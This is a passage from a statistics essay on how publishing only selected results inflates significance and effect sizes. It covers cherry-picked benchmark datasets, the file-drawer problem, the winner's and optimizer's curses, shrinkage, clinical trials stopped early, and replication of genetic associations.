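then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the reporter can choose $k$ results whose p-value is $\alpha$ or less. Roughly, if the reporter publishes any fixed share below one half, a long enough list is almost certain to be significant.

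The phrase "with probability at least $\delta$" in the paper must be a slip, because the proof establishes $1-\delta$. The printed version would also be strange, because a smaller $\delta$ requires more published results but would give a weaker guarantee.

The proof starts from the condition for significance. The average of the published results must be at least $\bar\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)/\sqrt{k}$, and the average of any group is at least its weakest member. If the $k$-th largest result clears this bar on its own, the whole group does too. In terms of ranked p-values, it is enough that

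$$p_{(k)} \le \bar\Phi\left(\frac{\bar\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)}{\sqrt{k}}\right).$$

At $\alpha = 0.05$, the right-hand side is 0.30 for ten published results and 0.43 for a hundred. A list of a hundred results is therefore significant if the worst of them has a p-value of 0.43, which on its own is not evidence of an effect.

The next step shows how quickly this limit approaches one half. Komiyama and Maehara use two simple facts: $\bar\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)$ is at most $\sqrt{2\ln(1/\alpha)}$, and the normal density is never more than 1. Together these put the limit at or above

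$$\frac12 - \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\alpha)}{k}},$$

and the condition $k \ge 8\ln(1/\alpha)/\varepsilon^2$ makes the square root at most $\varepsilon/2$. So the group is significant whenever $p_{(k)}$ is at most $\frac12 - \frac{\varepsilon}{2}$.

We still have to show that $p_{(k)}$ is usually that small. It follows the Beta($k$, $N+1-k$) distribution, and its mean, $k/(N+1)$, is below $\frac12-\varepsilon$. Marchal and Arbel's sub-Gaussian bound implies that $p_{(k)}$ exceeds its mean by more than $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2N)}$ with probability at most $\delta$. If this square root is at most $\varepsilon/2$, the proof is complete.

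The theorem's conditions don't quite guarantee a large enough $N$ for this last step. A deviation of at most $\varepsilon/2$ requires $N \ge 2\ln(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$. Since $N$ is more than twice $k$, the first lower limit on $k$ guarantees only half of that. The other lower limit gives $N > 16\ln(1/\alpha)/\varepsilon^2$, which is enough if $\delta \ge \alpha^8$. At $\alpha = 0.05$, $\alpha^8$ is about $4 \times 10^{-11}$, so the gap affects only readers who want near-absolute certainty. The theorem still holds for them because the normal density never exceeds 0.40. Using 0.40 instead of 1 in the previous step reduces the loss there from $0.5\varepsilon$ to $0.2\varepsilon$. This leaves $0.8\varepsilon$ for the deviation, which is at most $0.71\varepsilon$ under the conditions as printed.

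### How many published results the theorem requires

If the reporter publishes a third of the results, $\varepsilon$ is 1/6, and at $\alpha = 0.05$ the theorem requires at least 863 published results out of 2,589. If the reporter publishes 45%, it requires at least 9,587 published results. Since $\varepsilon$ has to be below 1/2, the minimum is at least 96 for any share. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the developer who publishes ten results out of 30, or any list of datasets that a paper on classification is likely to contain.

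When there is no real effect, combining the best three of nine independent results gives a z-score of 1.73 on average, above the significance cut-off of 1.645. Combining the best eight of 24 is enough for a 95% chance of a significant result.

Replacing the group's average with its weakest member accounts for only a small part of this discrepancy. When the reporter publishes a third of a large number of null results, the weakest published result is about 0.43 and the average is 1.09. For 0.43 to clear the bar, $k$ has to be 15. The increase from 15 to 863 comes from the rest of the proof, which uses convenient but crude inequalities and makes the result nearly certain. Using the weakest member is also why the published share must be below one half.

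### The average of the top fraction

A direct calculation removes that condition. Let $q$ be the published share, let $c$ be the cut-off that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $q$, and let $\varphi$ be the standard normal density. The derivative of $\varphi(x)$ is $-x\varphi(x)$, so

$$\int_c^\infty x\varphi(x)\,dx = \varphi(c),$$

and the average of all values above $c$ is $\varphi(c)/q$. Plant and animal breeders use the same expression to calculate how far the individuals they select stand above the rest. They call it the selection intensity, and *The statistical theory of linear selection indices from phenotypic to genomic selection* notes that it is also the "inverse Mill's ratio" of the normal distribution.

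The reader multiplies the published average by $\sqrt{k}$, so the z-score that a useless method gets is about

$$\sqrt{k}\,\frac{\varphi(c)}{q}.$$

If the share stays the same, $\varphi(c)/q$ is a constant, and the z-score grows like $\sqrt{k}$ without limit, while the cut-off for significance stays at 1.645. Averaging shrinks the noise but not the bias from selection, and the reader's test cannot distinguish that bias from a true effect.

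The formula is exact only for large numbers of trials and gives slightly high values for small ones. The exact value is the average of the expected values of the $k$ largest order statistics. In *Optimization of family sizes in sets of crosses*, Okoye, Frisch and Herzog (2026) use this exact version to decide how many barley or wheat lines to grow from each pair of parents. Breeders gain from selection because offspring inherit part of the selected plants' advantage, whereas the advantage of results selected from a useless method is all noise.

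For ten results out of 30, the formula gives an average z-score of 3.45 and the exact calculation gives 3.35, a p-value of about 0.0004. For five out of ten, the figures are 1.78 and 1.65. The theorem doesn't apply when exactly half the results are published, however long the list. The developer who runs ten datasets and drops the worse half still gets a significant result about half the time.

Dropping only the worst tenth of the results can be enough to inflate significance. With 72 results out of 80, the formula gives 1.65 and the exact value is 1.62, so the false alarm rate is just under one half, compared with 5% for someone who publishes all 80. The published results include many in which the new method loses. The weakest is typically about $-1.2$, so an argument that relies on the weakest member can't work here. The average of the 72 is about 0.19 above zero, and 72 results are enough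 to make that difference look significant.

The limit of one half therefore comes only from the method of proof. The ratio $\varphi(c)/q$ is positive for every share below 100%, so publishing any fixed share below 100% leads to false claims if the list is long enough. If only the worst 1% of results are dropped, it takes about 3,700 published results to reach the cut-off on average. That would be a very large number of datasets, but it is not unusual for test questions or patients.

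### How many results the reporter has to leave out

We can use the same arithmetic to find how many unfavorable results the reporter must leave out. A useless method's results add up to zero on average, so a positive total among the published results is offset by a negative total among the unpublished ones. To be significant, $k$ published results need a total of $1.645\sqrt{k}$. The reporter leaves out the worst results, and each omission raises the total substantially, often by 1.5 or more, so the number to leave out grows no faster than $\sqrt{k}$.

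The table shows the smallest number of trials at which the average z-score reaches 1.645. With that many trials, the reporter has a roughly even chance of making a false claim.

| Published results | Trials needed | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 12 |
| 2 | 9 | 7 |
| 3 | 9 | 6 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 10 | 16 | 6 |
| 30 | 37 | 7 |
| 100 | 110 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1,022 | 22 |

(For a single result, an exactly even chance takes 14 trials rather than 13, because the largest of several null results has a skewed distribution and its mean is above its median.)

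A reader who asks for five results instead of one makes a false claim easier to produce, because it takes ten trials instead of 13. Beyond five, each extra result requires about one more trial, so the reporter has to hide very few additional results. To match the shortest list in *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation*, which has two datasets, a developer with a useless method would have to run nine and drop seven. To match the longest, which has 19, the developer would have to run 25 and drop six. The longer list is far better evidence if nobody selected the results, but it gives almost no protection against selection beyond requiring the developer to do 25 runs.

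Significance is still inflated if the reader uses a test that doesn't assume a normal distribution. Komiyama and Maehara name the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses only the signs and relative sizes of the results, as the counterpart to their z-test, but leave its analysis to later work. If all $k$ published results are gains, the one-sided Wilcoxon p-value is $2^{-k}$. A useless method wins on about five datasets out of ten, and a developer who publishes only those five wins gets a p-value of 1/32, or about 0.031.

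### When the pool of trials is limited

So far we have assumed that the reporter can run more trials whenever the reader demands more results. In some fields that isn't possible because the number of datasets is limited. Suppose there are exactly 30.

| Published out of 30 | Average published result | Average z-score | P-value at that z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.04 | 2.04 | 0.021 |
| 3 | 1.67 | 2.90 | 0.002 |
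| 8 | 1.20 | 3.38 | 0.0004 |
| 15 | 0.78 | 3.01 | 0.001 |
| 20 | 0.53 | 2.37 | 0.009 |
| 25 | 0.29 | 1.45 | 0.074 |
| 30 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The z-score rises at first because the benefit of averaging more results outweighs the lower value of each additional one. It peaks at eight results out of 30. For large $N$, the peak is at a share of about 27%, where $\varphi(c)/\sqrt{q}$ is largest. A reader who demands eight results instead of one ends up with a p-value more than 50 times smaller for the same useless method. The published gain is less exaggerated, falling from 2.04 to 1.20, but the smaller p-value misleads the reader more about whether there is any effect.

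Past the peak, asking for more results starts to lower the average z-score, but the reader has to ask for 25 of the 30 before it falls below 1.645. At that point it would be simpler to ask for all 30. Dau and colleagues reject the usual excuse for leaving results out, lack of space. They point out that a scatter plot can summarize any number of datasets and that authors can put the full figures online.

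Roque and colleagues tested the remedy on their fixed pool of 13 forecasting datasets by varying how many an author had to report. With three datasets, 54% of the methods could rank first and 92% could rank in the top three. Requiring six instead of three reduced the risk of naming the wrong method as the best by about 40%, but 77% of the methods could still rank in the top three. TCN, a neural network, could rank first on a well-chosen set of six, although its rank on individual datasets ranged from first to last.

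Longer lists helped more in this experiment than I would expect from the table for 30 trials. I think this is because six datasets are almost half of the pool, and because Roque and colleagues looked at ranks rather than significance. A method that ranks first on three datasets doesn't rank any higher by ranking first on six, whereas a z-score rises with each additional result that is as good as the previous ones.

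### Selection by significance in a whole literature

The growth with $\sqrt{k}$ was known in another setting well before 2018. Scargle (1999), in *The "File-Drawer" Problem in Scientific Inference*, considers what happens when scientists combine published studies of the same effect but journals publish only the significant ones. In his example, 1,000 teams study an effect that doesn't exist, and only the 50 or so that reach a z-score of 1.645 publish.

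The published z-scores average 2.06, which is $\varphi(c)/q$ with $q = 0.05$, so each of the 50 studies is only modestly significant. Combining them gives a z-score of $2.06 \times \sqrt{50} \approx 14.6$ and a p-value of about $10^{-48}$. This filter produces a p-value that small nearly every time, yet a reader who saw it would rule out luck.

Real filters leak. Scargle therefore also considers journals that publish every significant study and a fraction $s$ of the others. The average published z-score is then

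$$\frac{(1-s)\,\varphi(c)}{s + (1-s)q},$$

where the denominator is the share of all studies that get published. Scargle's printed formula has only $q$ in the denominator, which is correct when $s = 0$ and much too small otherwise. If half of the non-significant studies appear, the printed formula gives an average of 1.03 and the correct one gives 0.098. Scargle concludes that even a very small file drawer causes a large bias unless $s$ is close to 1, and the corrected formula doesn't support a claim that strong.

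It does support a weaker claim. As long as $s$ is below 1, the average is above zero and the combined z-score grows with $\sqrt{k}$. At $s = 1/2$, the combined z-score reaches 1.645 at about 280 published studies, out of about 535 that teams carried out. Few single questions have that many published studies, so partial selection of this kind is less of a danger than picking strictly from the top.

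### Simulated false claims

Komiyama and Maehara checked their theorem by simulation. They drew null results from a standard normal distribution, let the reporter publish the top third, and counted how often the published group was significant at the 0.05 level. They ran 1,000 simulations for each number of published results they tested. The share of false claims rose with the number of published results, as the theorem predicts, even when that number was far below the range the theorem covers.

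They add that the exact numbers matter little as long as the reporter publishes clearly fewer than half of the results. This fits the calculation for 30 trials, where publishing 15 results instead of ten lowers the average z-score only from 3.35 to 3.01.

False claims became easier to make in a further simulation, where the reader doesn't know the variance and estimates it from the published results. This happened even though the reader used a t-test, which is normally more cautious (for ten results, its cut-off is 1.83 instead of 1.645). Komiyama and Maehara explain that selected results are more alike than unselected ones, so the reader underestimates the noise. The ten largest of 30 null results typically have a variance of about 0.29 instead of 1, and dividing by the smaller standard deviation raises the test statistic from about 3.4 to about 6.

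(The paper's formula for the estimated variance divides the sum of the squared results by $k-1$ without first subtracting their average. For the top ten of 30 that would give about 1.6, more than the true variance. The explanation makes sense only with the usual estimate, so this is probably another misprint.)

The fictional report by Dau and colleagues on a distance measure that ignores the first quarter of every series shows the same thing with real data. The 20 published reductions in error average 2.7 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.7 points. A t-test gives $t = 7.1$ and a p-value below one in a million. The worst loss mentioned earlier, 23 points on an unpublished dataset, is about 15 of those standard deviations below the published average. A reader who sees only the 20 results has no reason to suspect that such a large loss is possible.

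### Making the worse of two real methods win

The simulations concern methods that make no difference, but Komiyama and Maehara also tried to reverse a real difference between two standard methods. They collected 66 datasets for binary classification, in which a program assigns each case to one of two classes. They used these to compare logistic regression, which adds up weighted features of each case, with gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees.

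To put the datasets on a common scale, they scored each method with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{s - s_{\text{base}}}{1 - s_{\text{base}}},$$

where $s$ is the method's score and $s_{\text{base}}$ is the score of a program that assigns every case to the larger class. A method no better than that program gets 0, and a perfect one gets 1. Gradient boosting did better on most of the datasets, and its average lead was about 0.13.

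The reporter in the experiment wanted to promote logistic regression and published the five datasets on which it did best relative to gradient boosting. After rescaling to unit variance, the z-test gave a p-value of about 0.0026 in favor of logistic regression. Komiyama and Maehara report the same conclusion for any number of published datasets from five to ten.

That p-value corresponds to a z-score of 2.79, or an average lead of 1.25 standard deviations on the five datasets. If the two methods had been equally good and the differences normally distributed, the top five of 66 would have given a z-score of about 4.1. The actual z-score is lower because logistic regression is really the worse method, which offset part of the inflation from selection.

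When the true effect isn't zero, the average of the top fraction is $\mu + \varphi(c)/q$. If this sum is positive, the z-score still grows with $\sqrt{k}$, so publishing the best third can make a method look significantly better even if it is worse by as much as one standard deviation. If the sum is negative, publishing more results makes the z-score more negative. If logistic regression were about 0.6 standard deviations worse on average, we would expect the top five results to give a z-score of 2.79. The best 33 of the 66 would then give a z-score of only about 1.2, which is not significant. Requiring results from half of the datasets would therefore have blocked this claim, but it would not stop a method with no true effect from looking significantly better.

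In the simulations, every gain is noise and would disappear if someone repeated the trial. But with the 66 datasets, logistic regression may well be the better choice for some or all of the five published ones, so repeating those experiments can't show that the general claim is false.

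## The winner's curse: how far a selected result overstates the effect

Selecting the best result inflates the size of the reported effect as well as its significance. When the developer with 30 datasets publishes only the largest gain, that gain averages about two standard deviations, all of it noise because the method does nothing. If the method worked, the same two standard deviations would be added to its true effect. A result selected for being the highest tends to overstate its true value, which statisticians call the winner's curse.

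### Oil leases

The name "winner's curse" comes from auctions. In 1971 three petroleum engineers, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, published an article on bidding for drilling rights. Thaler (1988) sets out their argument in *The Winner's Curse*. Several companies bid for a tract that is worth the same to all of them. Each relies on its own experts, whose estimates are right on average but vary widely. The company with the highest estimate tends to bid the most, so the winner is usually a company whose experts guessed too high.

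Thaler distinguishes two versions of the curse: either the winner pays more than the tract is worth, or the tract is worth less than the winner's experts predicted. The second version applies to published results, and it can happen even when the winner makes a profit.

In a 1969 sale in Alaska, the winning bids totaled $900 million, while the second-highest bids totaled $370 million. Thaler also describes a classroom experiment with 48 auctions of jars, each worth $8. The students' guesses averaged $5.13, but the winning bids averaged $10.01.

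The evidence that oil companies lost money is weaker. One analysis of 1,223 leases in the Gulf of Mexico found an average loss of about $192,000 per lease. Another, which made different assumptions about prices and interest, found profits. Kagel and Levin (2001) report in *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse* that many economists doubted the claim because it required experienced bidders to repeat the same mistake for years. A company might also have spread the story to persuade its rivals to bid less.

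That dispute is about whether bidders allow for the bias. The bias itself follows from arithmetic, and *On Competitive Bidding* confirmed it with a formal model in 1975. An oil company can protect itself by bidding well below its estimate, but researchers usually report their top result without correcting it.

### The expected maximum of N results

Suppose all $N$ trials have the same true effect and their noise is independent and standard normal. The winner then overstates the effect, on average, by the expected maximum of $N$ standard normal variables.

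| Trials $N$ | Expected maximum | $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 2.80 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 5.26 |

The last column is an upper bound with a short proof. For any positive $\lambda$,

$$e^{\lambda E[\max v_i]} \le E\big[e^{\lambda \max v_i}\big] \le \sum_{i=1}^{N} E\big[e^{\lambda v_i}\big] = N e^{\lambda^2/2}.$$

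The first step holds because the exponential function curves upwards, so the average of the exponentials is at least the exponential of the average. The second holds because the largest of $N$ positive numbers is at most their sum. Taking logarithms and dividing by $\lambda$ gives

$$E[\max v_i] \le \frac{\ln N}{\lambda} + \frac{\lambda}{2},$$

and the right-hand side is smallest at $\lambda = \sqrt{2\ln N}$, where it equals $\sqrt{2\ln N}$. Nothing in the proof requires the trials to be independent. It also works for any noise that is sub-Gaussian with variance factor 1.

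The maximum grows slowly because the tail of the normal distribution thins out fast. A standard normal variable exceeds 2 about once in 44 draws, 3 once in 741 and 4 once in 31,600. Raising the typical maximum from near 2 to near 3 therefore takes about 17 times as many trials, and getting from 3 to 4 takes another 43 times as many. Going from ten trials to 100 cuts the average smallest p-value by a factor of about nine but raises the average largest result by only 63%.

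The overstatement is the number in the table times $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the noise. Halving the noise halves the overstatement, while cutting the number of trials from 100 to ten reduces it by only 39%. Making each trial larger, which lowers the noise, therefore usually reduces the overstatement more than running fewer trials.

The slow growth depends on the shape of the noise. In Kagel and Levin's laboratory auctions, each bidder's estimate is uniformly distributed within $\epsilon$ of the true value. The largest of $n$ uniform draws between 0 and 1 has a mean of $n/(n+1)$, so the highest estimate is too high by an average of

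$$\frac{n-1}{n+1}\,\epsilon.$$

This is 60% of $\epsilon$ with four bidders and 75% with seven, and it never exceeds $\epsilon$. Capen's group assumed lognormal errors, which multiply the true value instead of adding to it. If an error of one standard deviation doubles the estimate, the highest of ten estimates is typically about 2.9 times the true value, and the highest of 100 is about 5.7 times the true value.

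### The optimizer's curse

So far the options have all been equally good. Usually they aren't, and whoever picks the highest estimate hopes to find a better option. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the chosen option will on average turn out worse than its estimate. This is called the optimizer's curse, and it is the winner's curse for someone choosing among options. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by a co-author of an overlapping 2007 article, traces the term to a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler.

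The overstatement doesn't require normal noise or equally good options. The highest estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option, which on average equals that option's true value. The chosen option's true value can't be higher than that. The expected disappointment is therefore never negative, and it is zero only if noise never changes which option wins.

The size of the overstatement depends on how far apart the options' true values are. Smith and Winkler simulated three options with evenly spaced true values and noise of standard deviation 1, but an error in their program made the overstatement look too small. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives new figures.

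| Gap between neighbouring options | Chance of choosing the best | Disappointment as first printed | Corrected disappointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.00 | 0.07 |

At a gap of 1, the decision-maker picks the best option almost three times out of four but still overestimates it by about half a standard deviation.

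### How much of the winner's lead is real

A simple model divides the winner's lead into skill and luck. Let the true values $\theta_i$ of the options be normal with mean $\theta_0$ and variance $\tau^2$, and let each observed result be $v_i = \theta_i + \text{noise}$, where the noise is normal with variance $\sigma^2$. The observed results then have variance $\tau^2+\sigma^2$, so the winner leads the average by $\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$ times the expected maximum from the table. On average,

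$$\text{real share} = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}, \qquad \text{illusory share} = \frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}.$$

To see why, call the real share $B$ and consider what is left of an option's true lead after subtracting $B$ times its observed lead:

$$(\theta_i-\theta_0) - B(v_i-\theta_0).$$

The remainder's covariance with $v_i$ is $\tau^2 - B(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$, which is zero. For jointly normal variables, zero covariance means independence, so the remainder averages zero whatever $v_i$ is, even when $v_i$ is the highest of all.

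Suppose a hospital has to choose one of ten models for predicting a disease. It tests each on a separate sample of 1,600 patients, and the average accuracy is 80%, so the noise in each score has a standard deviation of about one percentage point. In the first case, the models come from ten different teams and their true accuracies have a standard deviation of three points. True differences then account for 9/10 of the variance in scores. The winner scores about 4.9 points above average, of which 4.4 come from being a better model and 0.5 from luck.

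Now suppose the ten models are versions of a single model, trained from different random starting points, and their true accuracies have a standard deviation of only half a point. The real share drops to 1/5, so although the winner scores about 1.7 points above average, only about 0.3 points of that lead are real. The hospital loses nothing by using this model, but it should expect an accuracy of 80.3% rather than 81.7%.

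The real and illusory shares of the winner's lead don't depend on the number of options. If the hospital tests 100 models from different teams instead of ten, the winner's real lead rises from 4.4 to 7.1 points, and the illusory part rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The hospital gets a better model and a more exaggerated score. When people disagree about whether trying many options is good practice, often one side is focusing on the better model and the other on the exaggeration.

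The real part of the winner's lead over the average counts only if the claim is about the winner itself. If the claim is about a method in general, as with the five datasets that favored logistic regression, the whole lead is misleading.

### Shrinkage and where it fails

The decomposition implies a correction. The best estimate of an option's true value is

$$\hat\theta_i = \theta_0 + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}(v_i-\theta_0),$$

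which moves each result towards the average by the illusory share of its lead. Statisticians call this shrinkage. It is also what the hierarchical Bayesian analysis in Smith and Winkler's paper does in the normal case, with the spread of true values serving as the prior distribution.

Shrinkage keeps the options in the same order if they are all equally noisy, but it can reorder them if they aren't. Suppose the true values have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An option that scores 3 with a noise standard deviation of 2 shrinks to 0.6, while one that scores 1.5 with a noise standard deviation of 1 shrinks to 0.75 and now ranks higher. In an example from Statistics Done Wrong's *Stopping rules and regression to the mean*, the Pennsylvania schools with the highest average test scores are nearly all small, and so are those with the lowest, because an average over fewer students is noisier.

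We need a value for $\tau^2$. We can estimate it by subtracting the known noise variance from the observed variance, but the estimate is poor with only ten options, because the variance of ten results has a standard error almost half as large as the variance itself. For the ten versions of a single model, the observed variance should be 1.25, with a standard error of about 0.6, and noise accounts for 1 of that 1.25, so the hospital could not tell whether the versions differ slightly or not at all.

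The normal model shrinks exceptional options too much if there are a few of them, and it shrinks the top result too little if the noise occasionally produces very large errors. An analyst who knows beforehand that one option belongs to a better group shouldn't shrink it towards the average of the rest. *Valuing Winners* (2026) compares other corrections and finds that cross-fitting, which uses separate data for choosing and estimating, works best when the options are similar.

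The most serious problem arises when a reporter publishes only the winning result, because the reader then has to guess the average and the spread from other evidence.

### Results that pass a significance threshold

Many results are published because they passed a significance threshold, rather than because they were the best of several. This also exaggerates effects, even if there was only one trial. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, measure this with the exaggeration ratio, the expected absolute size of a significant estimate divided by the true effect. The ratio depends on the study's power, the probability that it finds a significant result given the true effect.

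| True effect, in standard errors | Power, two-sided test at 0.05 | Exaggeration ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 80% | 1.12 |
| 2 | about 50% | 1.4 |
| 1 | 17% | 2.5 |
| 0.65 | 10% | 3.7 |

An estimate has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant, so if the true effect is half that size, a significant estimate must be at least double the true size. Gelman mentions a study in which a program for young children was estimated to raise their later earnings by 42%, with a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 82%. The standard error was therefore about 20 percentage points, and any estimate much below 40% would not have been significant.

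Gelman and Carlin's main example is a survey of 2,972 people in which the most attractive parents had daughters 56% of the time and the others 48%, a difference of eight percentage points (p = 0.015). The literature on sex ratios suggests that any true difference is well below one point. Even if it were a full point, a significant result from a survey of this size would overstate it eightfold on average and would have the wrong sign 19% of the time. If it were 0.3 points, a significant result would overstate it 25-fold on average.

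Picking the best of several results exaggerates strong effects much more than applying a significance threshold does. If the true effect is five standard errors, nearly every trial passes the threshold, so the exaggeration from the threshold is negligible. The best of ten such trials, however, averages 6.5 standard errors, about 31% too high. For weak effects, both kinds of selection can operate at once, as when a reporter picks the best of several results and a journal accepts it only if it is significant.

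Calculating the ratio requires an assumed true effect, which Gelman and Carlin insist must come from outside the study because the study's own estimate may be inflated. Gelman (2016), in *More on my paper with John Carlin on Type M and Type S errors*, says he wouldn't typically use these tools himself because he doesn't want to summarize results by their significance. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, finds this surprising, since the 2014 article recommends the calculations both before and after data collection. Gelman's reluctance is reasonable for his own analyses, but readers of journals that favor significant results see estimates that have already been selected for significance, whatever they think of significance testing.

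### Medical trials stopped early

Researchers often check a clinical trial's results before it is complete and stop it if the treatment already looks clearly beneficial. A trial is more likely to stop when chance has favored the treatment, so the results at that point tend to overstate its benefit.

Bassler, Briel and colleagues (2010), in *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects*, compared 91 trials stopped early with 424 trials that addressed the same 63 questions but weren't stopped early. Reviewers who couldn't see the results judged whether the questions matched. Relative risk is the risk of a bad outcome with the treatment divided by the risk without it. On average, it was 0.71 times as high in the stopped trials as in the others (95% interval 0.65 to 0.77). If the other trials showed a relative risk of 0.80, a 20% reduction, the stopped trials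 would show about 0.57, a 43% reduction. The differences were large in stopped trials with fewer than 500 outcome events, such as deaths or heart attacks.

Berry, Carlin and Connor (2010) objected to the comparison group in a letter to the journal, pointing out that each trial's results had determined which group it fell into. Trials that could have stopped early but didn't had less impressive results, so the gap between the groups exaggerates the bias. In another letter, Goodman, Berry and Wittes argued that readers should shrink the estimate from a single trial and average the results when there are several.

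The objection is correct, but it doesn't remove the whole effect. Bassler and colleagues also compared the stopped trials with all trials, including the stopped ones, and got a ratio of 0.85. This comparison probably errs in the other direction, because its benchmark includes the inflated results. In their reply, the researchers accepted that the best figure could be anywhere from 0.71 to 0.85. At 0.85, a true reduction of 20% would still appear as 32%.

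A simulation avoids the problem because the true effects are known. Liu and Garrison (2022), in *Overestimation of benefit when clinical trials stop early*, simulated a million trials modeled on a typical trial that had stopped early. Eight physicians and pharmacists agreed on plausible true effects, including no effect for half of all drugs. About 4.7% of the trials passed the stopping threshold. Among these, the median observed risk reduction was 55%, while the median true reduction was 39%. The drug was harmful in fewer than 1% of them, so the stopped trials were usually wrong only about the size of the effect.

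Early stopping caused only part of the overstatement. When Liu and Garrison ran the same kind of trial to completion and kept the significant ones, the median overstatement fell from 15 percentage points to 5. Trials needed about 250 events to keep it below 5 points, whether or not they stopped early. When Liu and Garrison assumed that fewer drugs work, the overstatement in trials stopped early rose to 24 points, as the decomposition would suggest, because luck then explains more of the impressive results.

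In *Reflections on meta-analyses involving trials stopped early* (2013), Bassler's group accepts that pooling all trials with proper stopping rules overstates effects only trivially on average. The risk of overstatement is greater when a stopped trial is among the first and few others follow.

### Genetic associations and their replications

A genome-wide association study tests hundreds of thousands of genetic variants for a link with a trait such as height or a disease. To allow for about a million tests, researchers commonly require a p-value below $5 \times 10^{-8}$, which means the estimated effect must be about 5.5 standard errors from zero. A variant with a true effect of three standard errors passes about once in 140 studies, and when it does, its estimated effect is nearly double the true one. Some weak variants still pass because so many are tested.

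Replications reveal the exaggeration. *The projack* describes a psoriasis study that compared 1,350 patients with 1,400 other people, and a replication with 5,000 in each group. For ten of the most significant variants, the odds ratios in the replication were all closer to 1 (no association) than the original ones. The variant with the largest original odds ratio, 2.78, shrank comparatively little, as expected for an effect large enough to pass the significance threshold without luck.

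Palmer and Pe'er (2017), in *Statistical correction of the Winner's Curse explains replication variability*, found 332 papers on measurable traits that had attempted replications, of which 100 gave enough information to analyze. These 100 papers had tried to replicate 1,652 independent associations in new samples. If the original effect sizes had been accurate, about 91% of the associations should have been significant again at the 0.05 level, but only 48% were. Correcting each effect for the threshold it had passed lowered the expected rate to 54%, so the winner's curse accounts for almost nine-tenths of the shortfall.

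They traced the rest to two other causes. Some papers had replicated their results in people of different ancestry, and many had reported the maximum sample size instead of the number of people with data on each variant. In the 39 papers with neither problem, the corrected effects predicted 458 successful replications out of 707, and 457 occurred. The match is this close partly by luck. With a stricter threshold for replication, the corrected effects predicted 316 successes and 304 occurred, a difference still within the range of chance.

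Zou, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Accurate modeling of replication rates in genome-wide association studies*, conclude that the winner's curse often isn't enough to explain failed replications, and they add differences between studies to their model. This is compatible with Palmer and Pe'er's close match, which they got only after excluding papers in which the original and replication samples differed in ancestry or the sample sizes were unreliable. For the excluded papers, correcting for selection alone would still leave the predicted replication rate too high.

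## Whether selection changes what a result is worth as evidence

Statisticians agree that selected results tend to be too high. They disagree about whether a reader should give a result less weight on learning that it was the best of $N$. The argument for doing so has three premises:

1. A result supports a claim to the extent that it is more probable if the claim is true than if it is false.
2. What the reader observes is a report, and the probability of a report depends on how the reporter chooses what to publish.
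3. Publishing the best of $N$ results multiplies the probability of a given high value by a larger factor if there is no effect than if there is one.

If all three hold, a high value is weaker evidence of an effect when it is the best of $N$ than when it is the only result. Selection makes high values more common even for a method that works, so the shortened argument people often give, that luck makes high values common among the best of many, isn't enough to show this.

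### The same z-score from one trial and from the best of 20

The last premise follows from arithmetic. Suppose the developer's method either does nothing ($\mu = 0$) or has a true effect of one standard deviation of the noise ($\mu = 1$), and the reader considers the two equally likely.

If the developer ran one trial and got $z = 2.5$, the probability density of that result is $\varphi(2.5) = 0.018$ with no effect and $\varphi(1.5) = 0.130$ with an effect. Dividing the second figure by the first gives a likelihood ratio of 7.4. The reader's probability that the method works therefore rises from 50% to 88%.

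If the developer ran 20 trials and the best gave $z = 2.5$, one trial had to land at 2.5 and the other 19 below it. The density is

$$20\,\varphi(2.5-\mu)\,\Phi(2.5-\mu)^{19},$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. This is 0.31 with no effect and 0.70 with an effect, so the likelihood ratio is only 2.2 and the reader's probability rises to 69%.

The ratio is lower because 19 other results stayed below 2.5, which is less likely if the method works. For noise with any distribution function $F$, choosing the best of $N$ multiplies the likelihood ratio by

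$$\left(\frac{F(z-\mu)}{F(z)}\right)^{N-1},$$

and for a positive effect this is never more than 1. So the premise holds for every kind of noise, provided that the trials are independent and all have the same true effect.

The contrast is greater for larger effects. At $\mu = 2$, the single trial favors an effect by 20 to 1, but the best of 20 counts against it by 49 to 1, because the best of 20 such trials would average about 3.9, well above the observed result. With the best-fitting effect size for each case, the single trial favors an effect by 23 to 1 and the best of 20 by only 2.5 to 1.

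### Filtered evidence

The calculation treats "the best of 20 trials gave 2.5" as the observation, rather than "a trial gave 2.5", although both are true. Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, defends this choice with the example of a coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, each equally likely beforehand. Someone tosses it ten times and says that the 4th, 6th and 9th tosses came up heads. Yudkowsky argues that the probability that the coin favors heads could then be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose which tosses to mention.

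The probability varies widely across three possible rules. If the speaker picked those three positions before tossing, it is 89%. If the speaker names three heads at random whenever there are at least three, it is 59%. If the speaker names every head, the other seven tosses were tails, so the probability is 6%.

In a comment below the essay, Yudkowsky gives the example of a salesman who lists true points suggesting that a box contains a diamond. The listener's probability that it does should rise with each point and drop when the salesman stops, because stopping rules out any further points.

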